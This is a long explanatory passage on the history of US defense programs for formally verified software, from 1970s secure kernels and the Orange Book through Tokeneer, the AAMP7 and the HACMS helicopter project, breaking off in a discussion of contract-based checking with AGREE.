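# DARPA and US defense programs for verified software, assured autonomy and trustworthy learning systems

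## What assurance means and how DARPA runs a program

Since the 1970s, US defense agencies have paid for research on proving mathematically that computer systems behave as intended. Much of the funding has come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Department of Defense agency that funds high-risk research. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Early projects dealt with secure operating systems. Between 2012 and 2017, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program applied proof to the software of drones and a helicopter. In 2017 DARPA extended the effort to vehicles that contain neural networks, and since 2025 it has paid for AI that helps write mathematical proofs.

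The programs share a set of tools called formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous techniques for specifying, building and checking software or hardware. "Assurance" is a broader term that means justified confidence that a system will do what its users need and avoid harming them. Proof is only one way to get that confidence.

### A drone and an altitude rule

A survey drone, for example, might have a single rule that it must never drop below 30 meters in flight. Its control program reads the height once a second and picks a move. At 38 meters or more, the program may lower the drone by up to 5 meters. Below 38 meters, it raises the drone by 3 meters. Wind can push the drone up or down by at most 3 meters each second.

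Testing means flying the drone, or simulating flights, and checking its height. Tests can reveal a fault, but passing them doesn't rule one out. Suppose a programmer typed 37 where the design had 38. The drone would break the rule only if it began a full descent from between 37 and 38 meters and met a near-maximal downdraft in the same second. A thousand flights in light wind could all pass. Wing (2020) notes in *Trustworthy AI* that nobody can finish testing inputs one by one when a system has very many or infinitely many possible states.

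Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a model or program satisfies a stated specification, under stated assumptions. The specification is the precise statement of what the system must and must not do; here, that the height is at least 30 at every reading. Write *h* for the current height. The proof has two cases:

- If *h* is 38 or more, the next height is at least 38 − 5 − 3 = 30.
- If *h* is between 30 and 38, the next height is at least *h* + 3 − 3 = *h*, which is still 30 or more.

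So a drone that starts at 30 meters or higher satisfies the rule at every later reading, for any sequence of gusts within the limit. No number of flights could establish that. With the mistyped 37, the first case gives 37 − 5 − 3 = 29, and the proof fails exactly where the fault is. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard procedure, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample that shows how the violation happens.

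Real programs need far longer proofs. People often write them in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that checks every step. Building large proofs and repairing them whenever the software changes has become a specialty called proof engineering. Autoformalization aims to automate part of this work by translating ordinary mathematical or technical language into a form that a proof assistant can check. For machines with complicated motion, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the machine can enter from given starting states.

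A commander or regulator needs to know whether this drone is safe enough for this job, and neither the flights nor the proof can establish that. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes the usual layout, in which engineers break a top claim into smaller claims until they can support each one with a piece of evidence. For the drone, the proof would support the claim that the control rule is sound. Bench tests would support a claim about the altimeter's accuracy, and weather records together with a no-launch rule would support the 3-meter limit on gusts. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes wide use of assurance cases in aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare, and some regulators encourage them.

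An assurance case can cover matters that no proof reaches, such as maintenance and training. But people judge whether its argument holds, and they can persuade themselves that a weak argument is sound. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. It had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, but it "missed the key dangers", according to extracts from the official review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

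*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its negation as well as support it. The Nimrod argument would have been hard to defend under this test, because thirty years of flying is roughly what one would see from either a safe aircraft or one with a rare and fatal flaw. The proposal also recommends that authors record the doubts they considered and how they answered them.

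### What a guarantee covers

Wing writes the general form of a verified claim as *E, M ⊨ P*, meaning that the model *M* satisfies the specified property *P* if the assumptions about the environment *E* hold. Every formal guarantee has this form. It can fail because the specification is flawed, the assumptions are false, or the model does not match the world.

The drone's specification gives a height of 30 meters but doesn't specify what that height is measured from. If the engineers measured from the launch point, the drone can obey the rule and still fly into a hillside. It takes skill to notice such a gap when reading a specification. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand one well-known theorem about an operating system well enough to teach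 it.

The assumptions here include the 3-meter limit on gusts and an altimeter that reads correctly, so a 6-meter downdraft voids the guarantee. Larger systems have more assumptions. One example is seL4, a verified microkernel (a very small operating-system core that separates programs and controls how they communicate). *What the Proofs Assume* lists correct hardware and about 1,200 lines of startup code among seL4's assumptions. seL4's developers acknowledge that the confidentiality proof also rests on a false assumption, that the model captures every channel through which information can leak.

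The match between model and world is the hardest to check, because nobody has listed what the model omits. The drone model has only one height per second. If the real drone is at exactly 30 meters, a gust could push it down to 28 before it climbs back by the next reading. The drone would then have broken the rule even though the proof is still valid. Murray and van Oorschot give a real example, the "row-hammer" attack. Models of computer memory assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in this attack a program accesses some cells so intensively that others nearby change. The machine is then insecure, although the theorem about it remains true. The line between a broken assumption and a bad model is blurry, because any omission can be restated as an unwritten assumption. The practical difference is that engineers can check an assumption that somebody wrote down.

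*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined these failures in three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For instance, one server assumed that a single read call would always return a client's whole request, and crashed when it did not. Three bugs were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. In more than eight months, the team found none in the protocols, the intricate part that the proofs covered, although mature unverified systems have many bugs there. The sample is small, but the results support using both proof and testing.

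The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all in the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. A proof reduces how much of a system an engineer has to check for bugs, which is very useful but less than most people take "proved" to mean. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gets the wording about right with "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The DARPA brochure *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* is less precise. It claims that proof of correct behavior "implies someone cannot hack it", which is true only for attacks that the model includes.

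### Why neural networks are harder

Suppose we replace the drone's altimeter with a camera and a neural network that estimates height from pictures of the ground. The drone is now a cyber-physical system (a computer-controlled physical system) with a learning-enabled component, a part that learns its behavior from data. The two-case proof still works if the estimate is right, but someone has to show that it is.

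The first difficulty is writing the specification. Engineers would like to prove that for every picture of the ground the estimate is within a meter of the truth, but nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels are pictures of the ground, or what height each one shows. If engineers could do that, they would have little need for the network. Seshia and colleagues doubt that an exact specification is always possible for a similar part, a module that tells humans from other objects in front of a car. Researchers therefore often prove a related property, for example that small changes to the pixels of a given picture do not change the output much. Such a proof does not show that the original output was right.

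The control rule and the network also differ in where their behavior comes from. A programmer chose the 38 in the control rule for a reason and can defend it, whereas a network's numbers come from training, so confidence in them depends on future flights resembling the training data. Wing proposes adding the data to the formula, as *D, M ⊨ P*, where *D* includes data the system has not yet encountered. This makes the assumption explicit, but it can still be hard to check. Wing admits that a description of unseen data may simply repeat the assumptions used to build the network. Allowing every conceivable environment doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier then returns a great many counterexamples that could never occur.

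A network is also harder to repair than ordinary code. In ordinary code, a counterexample leads to a line that someone can fix. The usual remedy for a network is retraining, which is not guaranteed to remove the defect, according to DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*. Networks that keep learning in service are a further problem because current assurance methods assume that a system stops changing after deployment, according to the program page for DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*.

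Seshia and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to specify the behavior of the whole vehicle rather than that of the network. A requirement such as "stay above 30 meters" can be written without referring to pixels. But a proof that the drone meets it must still assume some bound on the network's error. Engineers can check for violations of such assumptions with a runtime monitor, which is software that signals when a system in operation violates its assumptions or safety limits. In runtime assurance, the monitor also hands control from an unverified controller to a simpler trusted one.

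### How DARPA works

President Eisenhower's administration founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It has no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year, most of it spent through contracts. In fiscal 2020, companies did 62% of the work and universities 18%. DARPA calls the organizations it funds "performers".

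Program managers matter more at DARPA than at most funding agencies. They come from universities, companies or government for three to five years, and their badges show the expiry date (DARPA 2016). They invent the programs, choose proposals without having to follow peer reviewers, and can end work that disappoints, though the agency's leadership must agree. To get a program approved, they answer questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, a DARPA director in the 1970s. One is what midterm and final "exams" will be used to judge success.

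DARPA announces a program through a Broad Agency Announcement, an open call for proposals. The 2022 call for ANSR, a program on neuro-symbolic AI (AI that combines neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logical reasoning), is typical. It divides the work into four "technical areas": algorithms, assurance methods, a vehicle and demonstrations, and evaluation. DARPA expected to fund several teams in the first area, at most two in each of the second and third, and one evaluator. The algorithm teams compete by taking different approaches to the same problem, but the contracts also require all performers to share information.

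The evaluator acts as a red team, a group that attacks a system to test its claimed protection. In ANSR, the evaluator alters the scenes that the AI must interpret, and the target is a performance loss below 5%. It is a strength that someone other than the builders runs the tests, but the evaluator is not fully independent, because the same program pays it and it helps refine the metrics.

ANSR has three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months. The earlier Assured Autonomy program had phases of the same lengths, and it had four technical areas, according to *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2017). Each ANSR phase ends with a demonstration, and the results against the metrics may determine whether funding continues. Engineers call this checkpoint "go/no-go". DARPA's managers accept some missed targets because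 they consider a portfolio without failures too timid.

DARPA is one of several defense bodies that fund this kind of research. It received about a fifth of the Defense Department's science and technology money in fiscal 2021. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive communications, has funded and evaluated secure systems for its own needs. Each military service has research laboratories tied to its missions. The Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, issued its own research call, *Resilient Autonomous Systems (RAS)* (2017), posted on SAM Daily. The basic-research offices, including the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, mostly support university scientists, often with no product in view. DARPA works with the services but doesn't report to them. The services sign most DARPA awards on the agency's behalf,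 as DARPA's *Contract Management* explains, so a paper that credits the Air Force Research Laboratory may well describe a DARPA project.

Every program has an end date. DARPA's *Our Research* archive page says the agency then "shifts its resources to other priorities", and the people who ran the program usually leave. The result survives only if a military service, a contractor or a commercial user adopts it, a step known as transition. One DARPA manager estimated that transition takes up to five or ten years, longer than most programs or their managers last. The budget also makes transition harder, because nearly all of DARPA's money is for research and early technology development, and turning a prototype into a fielded weapon takes money from budget categories that others control. The resulting gap is nicknamed the "valley of death". Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO)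 explained, in a report covered by Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), that the gap exists because buyers want more mature technology than the research side will pay to develop.

That report, GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), covered 150 programs that DARPA had completed between 2010 and 2014. GAO could not give a success rate because DARPA defined and tracked transition too inconsistently. In a random sample of ten programs, the factors that mattered most for transition were existing demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest. GAO concluded that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and recommended, among other things, that it assess each program's transition strategy at the regular milestone reviews. The department declined, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

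## Verified computing for defense before 2012

Defense agencies turned to proof because of a security problem with shared computers. Until the late 1960s they ran classified jobs in batches, on machines in locked vaults. Then time-sharing arrived, with much of its funding from ARPA (DARPA's original name), and people with different security clearances wanted to use the same machine at once. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission. By 1970 it wanted to handle those missions on mainframes that people without clearances also used, as Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner worked on the problem himself, first for the Air Force's research contractor MITRE and later for the computer maker Digital.

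A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware studied the question from 1967 to 1969. It concluded that no existing technology could protect classified information on a machine open to uncleared users, and that commercial operating systems were unlikely to help. Meanwhile, ARPA funded a prototype, ADEPT-50, that labeled classified files. An Air Force review in 1969 judged the prototype too risky and too limited, and the work ended, although the Airlift Command still wanted its shared machine.

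### The security kernel

In 1972 the Air Force convened a second panel, under Jim Anderson and Ted Glaser. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a new doctorate from MIT, was sponsoring the service's security projects, and his commanding officer, Colonel Edmund Gaines, had pressed for expert opinion to support them. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year. Its main technical idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach information against a security policy, protects itself from tampering, and is small and simple enough for people to analyze completely. Schell called an implementation of this idea a "security kernel". If one small program did all the enforcement, someone might be able to prove properties of that program and ignore the rest.

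Deliberately planted flaws were another reason to want more than testing. In the early 1970s Schell and Paul Karger attacked Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell that was more secure than its contemporaries, and found many flaws. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they write that any single flaw mattered considerably less than their demonstration that malicious software, such as a trap door or a Trojan horse, could subvert the protection mechanism itself. Testing may find an accidental bug, but a trap door that opens only for a secret input will pass any test whose author doesn't know that input.

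Proof needs a specification, and the Air Force paid MITRE and Case Western Reserve University to write one. The best-known version, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE, has two central rules. Write *L*(*x*) for the security level of a running program or a file. Then:

- a program *p* may read a file *a* only if *L*(*p*) ≥ *L*(*a*);
- a program *p* may write to a file *b* only if *L*(*b*) ≥ *L*(*p*).

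If a program *p* copies something from *a* to *b*, both rules apply, so *L*(*b*) ≥ *L*(*p*) ≥ *L*(*a*). Information can stay at the same level or move up, but never down, however many programs handle it. The second rule guards against Trojan horses, though it also stops a general from writing an unclassified memo during a Top Secret session. A text editor that the general borrows might secretly copy every open file into an unclassified one. The general is allowed to read those files, so only the second rule can stop the leak.

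Schell then arranged for the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell to fund a version of Multics rebuilt around a security kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully supported the funding. The project collapsed in 1976, early in the design phase.

### PSOS, KSOS and Gypsy

Steve Walker, the ARPA program manager for computer security, sustained the field after that. By the late 1970s the agency was funding or co-funding at least four secure operating systems. The NSA funded its own, the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) at the research institute SRI, starting before Anderson's panel finished.

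The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) was the most ambitious design of the group. SRI divided the system into layers, from the hardware up to the user's programs, and wrote a formal specification for each. A proof could then show that one layer's program met its specification, assuming that the layer below met its own. Programs could reach an object only through a capability, an unforgeable token that names the object and lists what its holder may do with it. SRI carried out sample proofs, but nobody built the whole system or proved it secure.

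Ford Aerospace's Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) was meant to be a practical system, with a security kernel under Unix. The proof effort went mainly into the design. A tool from SRI read the formal specification of each kernel operation, identified which data could influence which other data, and generated formulas stating that information flowed only to the same or a higher security level. A theorem prover then tried to prove the formulas, and a failed proof pointed to a possible leak. This check on the design was fairly automatic, but it would not have caught coding errors.

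Donald Good's group at the University of Texas also tried to verify code. Its language, Gypsy, let a programmer write a program and its specification together, and tools derived the formulas that had to be true for the program to meet the specification. In the early 1980s the group used Gypsy to verify a message filter for the Navy, a program of a few hundred lines that let through only messages meeting stated rules. Verifying a full operating system was not feasible. In another ARPA project, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted proofs of a secure Unix down to the code but finished only a small part of them.

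Lipner notes that government contractors built nearly all of these systems, and that researchers had not yet faced, or perhaps even noticed, the problem of getting their results into commercial products. Honeywell, ARPA's only computer manufacturer, did its work through its government contracting arm.

### The Orange Book and class A1

Around the end of the 1970s Walker, by then on the staff of the Secretary of Defense, changed the government's strategy from specifying secure computers to grading the ones that companies sold. In 1981 the department set up an evaluation center inside the NSA, with Schell as deputy director. In 1983 the center published its criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of the cover. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued the book as a mandatory standard for its own security evaluations. The book sorted products into seven classes.

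| Class | Name | What it chiefly added |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing; the product had missed the higher classes |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can restrict access to their own files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual accountability and audit logs |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Classification labels and rules that users can't waive |
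| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the security policy; a search for hidden channels |
| B3 | Security domains | A reference monitor small enough to analyze and test thoroughly |
| A1 | Verified design | A formal specification of the design, checked against the model |

A1 required no features beyond those of B3, but it required three steps to give more confidence in the system. The developer first wrote a mathematical model of the policy, like the two rules above, and proved that it was consistent. The developer then wrote a formal top-level specification of what the trusted part of the system did and showed that it was consistent with the model, using proof wherever tools existed and informal argument elsewhere. Finally, the developer connected the specification to the code, for which an informal argument was enough. The top grade therefore certified a verified design, as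 its name indicates, and the code could still contain errors. The book had a short chapter on what might lie "beyond" A1, including proofs about source code once tools made them practical.

A1 also required a formal search for covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the policy model does not cover. For example, a Top Secret program could either fill the disk or leave space on it each second, while an unclassified program tries to save a file and notes whether it succeeds. This passes one bit per second, although neither program has read or written anything it shouldn't. Developers had to find such channels, estimate how fast they could leak information, and justify any that remained.

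Few products reached that level. Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* gives three examples: Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer that began as part of the rebuilt Multics; GEMSOS, a security kernel now owned by Schell's company Aesec; and a network server from Boeing. Even with a graded product, whoever ran a computer center still had to get the whole installation approved for its particular use.

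Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing a security kernel for its popular VAX computers, aiming for an A1 rating that the kernel never received. The kernel divided one VAX into several virtual machines, each with its own security level and running one of Digital's ordinary operating systems. Customers could therefore keep their existing software. Compatibility with such software had been a weak point of earlier kernels. Karger, who had moved to Digital, and four colleagues described the result in *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991). The kernel ran well enough that they did much of their development work on top of it.

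Digital cancelled the product in 1990, when customers were already trying it out, because the company didn't expect enough orders to justify the expense. US export controls on highly assured systems also limited the market abroad. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) covers mainly engineering lessons from the project: access control, layering, minimization and the verification of assurance. Those lessons hold up, but engineering problems did not stop the kernel. The Defense Department had called for A1 systems in its standard but had not required its own offices to buy them. Lipner writes that, after investing heavily, the department and the industry largely abandoned both the Orange Book and its security model.

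### The argument that program proofs would fail

Many computer scientists thought program verification was misguided, and they drew their case from a paper that the US Army had helped to fund, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). They began by arguing that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through discussion and use rather than by checking a long chain of formal steps. An author explains the proof to a colleague at a blackboard, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. If the proof survives, others restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other fields. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. On this view, a proof is a message that becomes trustworthy because the community examines and uses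 it over a long time.

Proofs about programs don't get this treatment, because they are long, shallow and extremely dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would read those lines, explain them to a friend or reuse them in another proof. They concluded that program verification was "bound to fail" because people could only take such proofs on faith.

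The paper had other arguments that don't depend on the comparison with mathematics:

- What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somewhere there is a step that no proof can cover.
- A proof is worth something only if the specification and the program come from independent sources. In practice, when a program fails, its developers adjust each in the light of the other.
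- Real specifications are enormous and change constantly. The payroll of the French national railroad needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof about one version of a program may be useless for a version that differs by a line.
- Small verified algorithms don't add up to a verified system, since more than half of a typical production system is user interfaces and error messages.
- Belief in a proof encourages designers to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, had left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

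Some advocates of verification had retreated to defending it only for a few critical systems, such as missiles and air traffic control. The paper rejected that position too, arguing that no system large enough to do a real job could be verified, however critical it was.

Practitioners liked it. Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a Philadelphia company, wrote to the journal that it was the first article there worth enjoying since 1973, and that its practical value was in explaining why not to wait for proofs of correctness. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in a *Letter to the Editor* that same year, was less pleased. Lamport later granted that the paper contained excellent observations, but thought it had set sensible engineering against a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. (There were, Lamport admitted, quite a few of those.)

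The best reply is that a machine can check a proof while people work on understanding it. W. D. Maurer made this point in 1979 with a comparison to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Nobody reads a compiler's output either, but people trust it because they have used the compiler on a great many programs. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) developed the point in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. They argued that a traditional proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. A proof assistant can take over the certifying, and people can argue about the definitions, the statement and the main ideas, which are short enough to read. They also noted that large programs mostly work, which shows that people can manage very long formal texts.

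By then, some cases in mathematics had made the argument against formal verification harder to defend. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, relied on a large amount of computation. Referees for a leading journal worked on it for three years and reported that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to check the whole proof by machine. The 1979 paper describes a similar case, in which an American and a Japanese group published contradictory results in topology, exchanged proofs, and failed to find the error in either. De Millo and colleagues took this to show that calculation alone doesn't convince anyone, but it supports the use of proof checkers at least as well.

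Machine checking does not resolve the objection about informal requirements. Maurer conceded this, saying that a demonstration of correctness needs both a formal and an informal step, and the faulty specifications that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified prototypes support the objection. The argument about changing software also still largely holds, because somebody has to repair the proof after every change. According to the blog post *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), De Millo and Lipton both still stood by the paper at an online event in June 2021 that was advertised as a debate, and the moderator agreed with them. But their prediction that no verifier would ever accept a real system was wrong, as two defense projects of the 2000s helped to show.

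### Tokeneer and the AAMP7

In the early 2000s the NSA ran an experiment to find out whether high-assurance software had to be prohibitively expensive. It hired a British company, Praxis, to rebuild part of Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room. Tokeneer reads a visitor's smart card and fingerprint, decides whether to unlock the door, and issues a credential for the computers inside. The NSA did not plan to install the rebuilt software.

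Praxis first wrote a specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and then wrote the core of the system in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. SPARK programmers annotate each procedure with the conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and tools generate the statements to be proved and try to prove them. The core came to about 10,000 lines and took about 260 person-days, including specification, testing and management. This works out to roughly 38 lines per person per day, a respectable rate even for ordinary software.

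The NSA released the whole Tokeneer project in 2008, from the specification to the proofs, so outsiders could check the work, which De Millo and colleagues had said nobody would do. Only two problems had come to light by the time Yannick Moy and Angela Wallenburg examined the code for *Tokeneer: Beyond Formal Program Verification* (2010). They searched it systematically with several analysis tools and by hand, and found 20 more, about half of them serious enough to cause a failure in service. Only two of the defects were in the SPARK code. The others were in the supporting Ada code, which Praxis had not verified.

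The proofs mostly worked where Praxis applied them, and two defects in 10,000 lines is very few. Praxis proved that the code would not crash from errors such as arithmetic overflow and that it had selected security properties, but did not prove that it met every sentence of the specification. Tokeneer is also a single project by an expert team working on a well-understood problem, so its productivity figure may overstate what the method usually achieves.

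The second project returned to the question from 1970. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, made a processor called the AAMP7 that could run several programs in separate partitions, so that one chip could handle data of different classifications. The processor's microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside the chip, kept the partitions apart and was in effect a security kernel built into the hardware.

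Rockwell Collins and the NSA agreed on a formal definition of separation. It divides memory into segments and gives each partition access to certain segments. For each segment *g*, the policy lists the segments that may directly influence it. The theorem is that if two possible machine states have the same partition running, the same contents in *g*, and the same contents in every segment that the partition can access and that may directly influence *g*, then *g* will also have the same contents in both states after the next step.

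This amounts to separation because, if the two states differ only in a secret that belongs to another partition, the theorem requires *g* to end up the same whatever the secret is. *g* therefore can't have gained any information about the secret. The theorem also rules out interference, because another partition's data can change *g* only by a route on the list.

The company proved the theorem with ACL2, an automated theorem prover descended from the one used on KSOS. It proved the property for an abstract model of the processor, then showed that a much more detailed model, which followed the microcode closely, behaved the same way. Because the detailed model was handwritten, the NSA's evaluators compared it with the actual microcode line by line. In 2005 the agency certified that the AAMP7 could process everything from unclassified to Top Secret information at the same time. The proof was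 much closer to the running machine than A1 had required, and it covered a product intended for sale.

The theorem concerns only the contents of memory, so it does not rule out leaks through timing, and it assumes that the circuits beneath the microcode work. De Millo and colleagues had objected that real software is too large and changeable for proof. Rockwell Collins avoided this problem by verifying a small and stable part of the system.

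### CRASH and the tools of 2010

DARPA returned to the subject on a larger scale in 2010 with Clean-Slate Design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts (CRASH). Its program manager, Howard Shrobe, asked research teams to imagine redesigning the computer from the processor up, and took the immune system as a model. Some defenses would block whole classes of attack from the outset, as innate immunity does, while others would detect an attack, adapt and repair the damage.

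CRASH was broader than a verification program, but it did fund some verification work. It helped fund CertiKOS, a verified operating-system kernel developed at Yale. Another CRASH team, from SRI and the University of Cambridge, began work on CHERI, a processor that attaches bounds and permissions to the addresses a program uses, to prevent the program from accessing memory it shouldn't. Peter Neumann, one of that team's leaders, had worked on PSOS in the 1970s. CHERI's protected addresses are capabilities of the kind planned for PSOS, but this time there were processors that supported them.

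Verification had also become easier. DARPA attributes this to faster processors, better proof assistants, special logics for low-level code, more automation, and a decision to develop code and its proof together instead of trying to verify existing programs.

Much of the automation came from solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that can also contain things like arithmetic and arrays. To check the first case of the survey drone's altitude rule, an engineer would ask the solver for a height of at least 38 meters, a descent of at most 5 and a gust of at most 3 that together leave the drone below 30. If the solver establishes that no such numbers exist, that proves the case. By 2010 solvers could prove thousands of routine conditions that earlier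 teams had worked through by hand.

Defense money supported work on proof assistants from the beginning. Robin Milner built the first system called LCF in 1972, as Paulson (2025) recalls in *50 years of proof assistants*. He built it at Stanford, where ARPA funded the artificial intelligence laboratory. Its successor, developed at Edinburgh later in the decade, introduced the influential idea that only a small kernel of code could create a theorem, and only by applying the basic rules of logic. Users could write any automation they liked on top of the kernel. A bug in the automation might cause it to fail to find a proof, but could not produce a false theorem. Isabelle and Rocq both follow this design. It answers the charge of blind faith well, since a skeptic needs to trust the kernel but doesn't have to read the other 20,000 lines.

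The decision to write code and proof together probably mattered as much as the software. A finished program is full of shortcuts whose justification was never written down, so a verifier has to reconstruct it. A programmer who expects to prove the program correct will avoid the shortcuts and record the justification while writing the code. Two results from just before CRASH had shown how far this approach could go. CompCert, a C compiler from France, came with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does. The proof of seL4, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, covers every behavior of about 10,000 lines of C. Both teams had designed new software with the proof in mind rather than verifying an existing product, which was little help to a department whose weapons already ran on millions of lines of old code.

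## HACMS and the helicopter hardened by proof, 2012–2017

In 2010 researchers led by Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that anyone who plugged a computer into a car's diagnostic port could replace the software throughout the car. A modern car has 30 to 100 small computers, which control the brakes, the locks and much else, and the networks linking them were all connected. A year later the group showed they could take over the car's software without touching the car. They could infect a repair shop's diagnostic computer, exploit a bug in the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls, or keep phoning the car's built-in cellular unit until they got past its authentication, which took 128 calls on average. They also made a digital song that played normally on a PC but ran their code on the car's CD player.

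Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed HACMS for DARPA, use these attacks to explain the thinking behind the program in *The HACMS program* (2017). Military vehicles were similarly exposed. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, their builders had relied on keeping the computers off networks and on designs that few outsiders knew, but the computers increasingly ran common commercial software, and attackers had better tools for analyzing it. Patching holes after attacks also works badly for vehicles, because their software is hard to update and certification rules may restrict changes. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, engineers on the air team, call this usual cycle "patch and pray" in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

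DARPA had some reason to expect that proof could do better, because the verified microkernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert already existed. The program managers describe both as crucial to the decision to fund HACMS.

### Two teams, four vehicles and a red team

The program began in August 2012 and ran in three phases of 18 months. Rockwell Collins, the maker of the AAMP7 processor, assembled an air team to work on drones. It brought together Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that had built seL4. Their project cost $18 million, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* page. HRL led a ground team that included the Army's vehicle research center and worked on a small robot and a self-driving heavy transport truck.

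Each team had one vehicle that every researcher could study and another with restricted access. The air team's open vehicle was a small hobby quadcopter. The restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter because they could share all the code and a crash would cost little. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the helicopter, and their work also tested whether people outside the research groups could use them.

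A red team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles at the start and after each phase. The team had all the source code and design documents and attended design meetings. DARPA limited the contest to remote attacks, because an attacker can use the same remote attack on many vehicles at once, whereas physical tampering takes effort for each vehicle. DARPA also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

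The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles, and by February 2013 it had broken into them. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone itself. It compromised the Little Bird within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. (DARPA's account places the Little Bird break-in after the quadcopter had been secured. The engineers' article in Communications of the ACM, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, dates it to 2013, and Fisher, in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, also puts it at the start, so DARPA seems to have rearranged the order for the story.)

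### Building the software from a model

The air team drew its specification partly from public catalogs of known attacks and software weaknesses. Two of its requirements were that the drone "executes only well-formed commands from the ground station" and that it follows a set procedure if it loses the radio link. The team assumed that any command from an authorized user is legitimate, even one that destroys the aircraft, and that no software can stop an attacker from jamming the radio.

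The engineers then described the whole system in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL). An AADL model lists the processors, the programs, the connections between them and the data each connection carries. It leaves out the code inside each program, which keeps the model small enough to analyze.

A tool called AGREE checked a system's behavior using contracts. Each component's contract states what the component guarantees if its assumption is true, and the system as a whole has its own assumption and guarantee. Taking the component contracts as given, AGREE tries to prove that the system's guarantee follows from its assumption, and it produces a counterexample if the proof fails. Suppose the decryption component guarantees that it outputs only authenticated messages, and the link to the flight computer guarantees that it forwards only what the decryption component sends. Then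 every command reaching the flight computer is authentic. If a designer later connects the camera to the same link, the second guarantee no longer holds and the proof fails.

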